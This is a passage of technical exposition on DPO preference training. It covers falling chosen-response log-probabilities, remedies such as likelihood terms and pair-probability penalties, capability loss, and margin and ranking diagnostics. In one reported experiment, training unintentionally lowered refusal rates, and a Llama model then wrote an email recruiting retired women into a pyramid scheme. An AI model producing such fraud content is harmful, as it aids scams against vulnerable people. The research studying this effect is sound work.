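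One pass of DPO lowered the refusal rate, which it was meant to raise. On the training prompts, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. For example, before training, Llama twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email afterward.

Part of the drop may be due to a high learning rate. Razin and colleagues chose the largest rate that still lowered the loss, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is ten times a common value for DPO. IPO also lowered the chosen responses' log-probabilities, which is expected because its loss sets a target only for the difference between the log-ratios.

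They also tried three changes: adding a likelihood term on the chosen response, using pairs that contrasted a human-labelled refusal with a non-refusal, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. All three prevented the drop in refusals. The next table shows the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses.

| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
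|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on clearly different pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did, even though the chosen responses still became much less probable. A falling chosen sum is therefore a warning sign, but it isn't enough to tell whether the change is harmful. The filtered set had only about 18 pairs, though keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results.

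### A likelihood term on the chosen response

The simplest remedy is to give DPO a likelihood term like the one in CPO:

loss = −log σ(margin) − λ log π(y_w | x).

The second term falls only if the chosen response becomes more likely, so lowering both sums now increases that term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes such a term with λ = 0.2, which Meta added to preserve formatting and stop the chosen log-probability from falling. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) uses the same weight and calls the term crucial for performance. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a model that evaluates other models' answers, uses λ = 1 after trying 0.5 and 1.

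The effect of these weights depends on whether the likelihood term sums or averages over tokens. At β = 0.1, DPO initially pushes up the log-probability of each chosen token with a weight of 0.05. A summed likelihood term with λ = 0.2 adds 0.2 per token, four times as much. Averaged over 284 tokens, the mean response length in Llama 3's preference data, the same term adds only 0.0007. The DPO weight doesn't fall to that level until the margin reaches about 5. An averaged term of this size therefore has little effect early in training, and mainly stops the chosen response's log-probability from drifting down later.

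### Holding the pair's total probability

A likelihood term pushes up the chosen response's probability even if it has not fallen. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a penalty on changes in the pair's combined probability. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. B is the chosen response and A is the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 make B twice as likely as A, but only C has gained. If A and B must keep their total of 0.7, the same ratio gives about 0.23, 0.47 and 0.3.

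Whole-response probabilities are too small and too sensitive to length for this purpose, so the penalty uses p̄, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities:

penalty = λ × [log((p̄_w + p̄_l) / (p̄_ref,w + p̄_ref,l))]².

In the running example, three policies had the same DPO loss of 0.653 but gave the chosen answer very different probabilities, and the penalty distinguishes them. The reference values are 0.711 and 0.771, which total 1.482.

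| Policy sums (chosen, rejected) | p̄ (chosen, rejected) | Total | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.800, −1.900 | 0.766, 0.684 | 1.450 | 0.00005 |
| −1.022, −2.122 | 0.711, 0.654 | 1.366 | 0.0007 |
| −3.000, −4.100 | 0.368, 0.440 | 0.808 | 0.037 |

A total above 1 can't be a probability, so for longer responses the penalty only roughly preserves the pair's share of the probability. The principle is also a heuristic, because if both responses are poor, the optimal RLHF policy should lower their combined probability, which the penalty discourages.

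Im and colleagues tested the penalty on UltraFeedback together with a length-normalized DPO loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with a likelihood term | Averaged DPO with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 4.1% | 25.0% |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% |

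The abstract reports a relative gain of over 20% for Llama, but these figures give 15%. Part of the gain may come from averaging. The penalty itself added 0.7 to 1.9 points in a separate comparison with λ = 0. Llama's average on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell by 3.3 points with DPO and rose by 3.0 with the new loss.

Llama's collapse when trained with a likelihood term is hard to interpret, because the paper gives two very different win rates for this method on the older AlpacaEval, 76.4% and 93.5%. The same kind of term helped in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

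Im and colleagues also found that a small share of tokens accounts for much of the decline in log-probability. In a sample of 58,655 tokens scored by the DPO-trained Mistral, 4.9% had a log-ratio below −2, and these contributed about two thirds of the net fall. Many were common words, punctuation and line breaks. The log-probabilities of most tokens barely change, which helps explain how a model can write better answers while the sums fall.

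For Llama, the penalty kept the likelihood of the chosen responses nearly constant and made extreme tokens rarer. The evidence from Mistral and OLMo is less favourable. The average token log-ratio for Mistral was −0.48 with the penalty and −0.30 with DPO, and for OLMo it was −0.38 with the penalty and −0.16 with DPO. However, these averages don't separate chosen from rejected responses, and the runs with the penalty used about three times the learning rate of the DPO runs.

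### A stable chosen response and lost capability

Keeping the chosen response's log-probability stable does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with length-normalized DPO at β = 0.5 and an averaged likelihood term at λ = 0.5. Training updated only small matrices added to 8 of the model's 32 layers. The 549 training pairs concerned company filings. In 378 of them, the chosen response was a detailed answer and the rejected one was a shortened version without numbers and dates. In the other 171, the chosen response was a correct tool call and the rejected one had the wrong tool name.

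After 180 updates, the average margin on the training pairs was 7.1. The margin is β times a difference of per-token averages, so the log-ratios differed by about 14 per token. The average log-ratio was +0.05 for chosen responses and −14.2 for rejected ones, which means a typical rejected token had become more than a million times less likely. At every checkpoint, the fall in the rejected responses' log-probabilities accounted for at least 96% of the margin. In ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, a 100-token response with an average log-ratio of −14.2 would have an implicit reward of −142.

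The margin also depended on numerical format. Training used a version of the base model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. When the same trained matrices were applied to the uncompressed model, the margin was only 2.95, and a typical rejected token was about 370 times less likely than under the reference model. The tool-call pairs had a larger margin than the style pairs, whereas at 4 bits they had a smaller one. Margins from different formats are therefore not comparable.

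Yuan tested three tasks with 160 items each, repeating the training with eight random seeds.

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points | Change in log-probability of the correct answer, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 | −1.04 |
| Assign one of five labels to a query | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 | −1.47 |

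The last column uses the uncompressed model. Correct answers lost probability in all three tasks, even though the chosen responses in training did not. The loss of accuracy was far from proportional to the loss of probability. The model always picked the most probable token, so a correct answer can lose much of its probability and still be picked.

Labelling accuracy fell unevenly as the margin grew. It was already down 8.6 points at a margin of 0.75 and was lowest, at 58.7%, near a margin of 3. At that point, 20% of the outputs had an invalid format, often because the model invented a label such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Invalid outputs later became rarer, while wrong but valid labels became more common.

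The study has no run without the likelihood term, so it can't show whether the damage came from the falling log-probabilities of rejected responses, the push towards long chosen answers or something else. Ordinary forgetting is plausible because the training pairs contained no labelling examples, but they contained no extraction examples either, and the model kept its ability to do extraction.

If the collapse of rejected responses is the cause, limiting how far the probabilities of their tokens can fall might help. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines a likelihood term on the chosen response with a penalty on improbable tokens in the rejected response. The penalty is meant to preserve the correct grammar and partly correct reasoning that rejected responses often contain. Before it is multiplied by the overall weight of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.14 for a token with probability 0.5,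 21 for one with probability 0.01 and 76 for one with probability 0.001.

### Reading the training log

The margin alone cannot reveal displacement. At β = 0.1, each row below has a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127.

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Change in the chosen sum | Change in the rejected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +10 | −10 |
| −1 | −3 | −10 | −30 |
| +3 | +1 | +30 | +10 |

Dividing a response's implicit reward by β gives the change in its log-probability since the start of training, if the policy started as the reference model. With length normalization, the result is the average change per token.

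Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. It doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so it can be high even when the loss is high. If 90 pairs have a margin of 0.1 and 10 have a margin of −5, the reward accuracy is 90%, but the average loss is 1.08, which is higher than before training.

Pairs held out of training can show whether the policy has merely memorized its data, but they don't test abilities outside the preference data. In Yuan's study, the margin on 98 held-out pairs was 6.98, almost the same as on the training pairs, yet labelling accuracy fell sharply.

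### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

A positive margin means that the chosen response has gained log-probability relative to the rejected one since the start of training. Ranking accuracy measures whether the policy now gives the chosen response the higher log-probability, and the result can depend on whether sums or averages are used. In the earlier pair, the reference sums were −210 for the chosen response and −200 for the rejected one, and the policy sums were −206 and −201, so the margin is positive. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 280, the policy ranks the rejected response higher by sum but the chosen response higher by average, at about −0.69 per token against −0.72.

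| Measure | Chosen | Rejected | Ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | yes |
| Sum | −206 | −201 | no |
| Per-token average | −0.687 | −0.718 | yes |

In Meng and colleagues' comparison of DPO with SimPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs after DPO, which is no better than chance. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports ranking accuracies below 60% for most leading preference-trained models on common datasets, well below what the models would reach if they optimized their objectives perfectly.

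The paper attributes the gap to DPO's difficulty in correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model. If the reference model's summed log-probability is higher for the rejected response by g, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the margin exceeds βg. For g = 10 and β = 0.1, the margin must exceed 1, which corresponds to a loss of 0.313. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and each token has a log-probability of −0.7, g is 70 and the margin must exceed 7. By then the weight of the pair's updates is about 1/550 of its starting value, so training on the pair nearly stops before the order changes.

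When the sums rank a pair wrongly, the policy is more likely to write the exact rejected response than the exact chosen one. It will almost never write either if they are of ordinary length, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about its usual answers. The ranking can still be informative early in training, because ranking accuracy correlates strongly with win rate while the policy is close to the reference model.

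Reward accuracy kept rising as SimPO's target margin increased, even after the win rate had begun to fall, while the chosen responses' average log-probability dropped. Developers therefore also need to test the answers that the policy generates, including on tasks missing from the preference data. They need to do this at several points during training, because the invented labels that Yuan reported were most common midway and had partly disappeared by the end.
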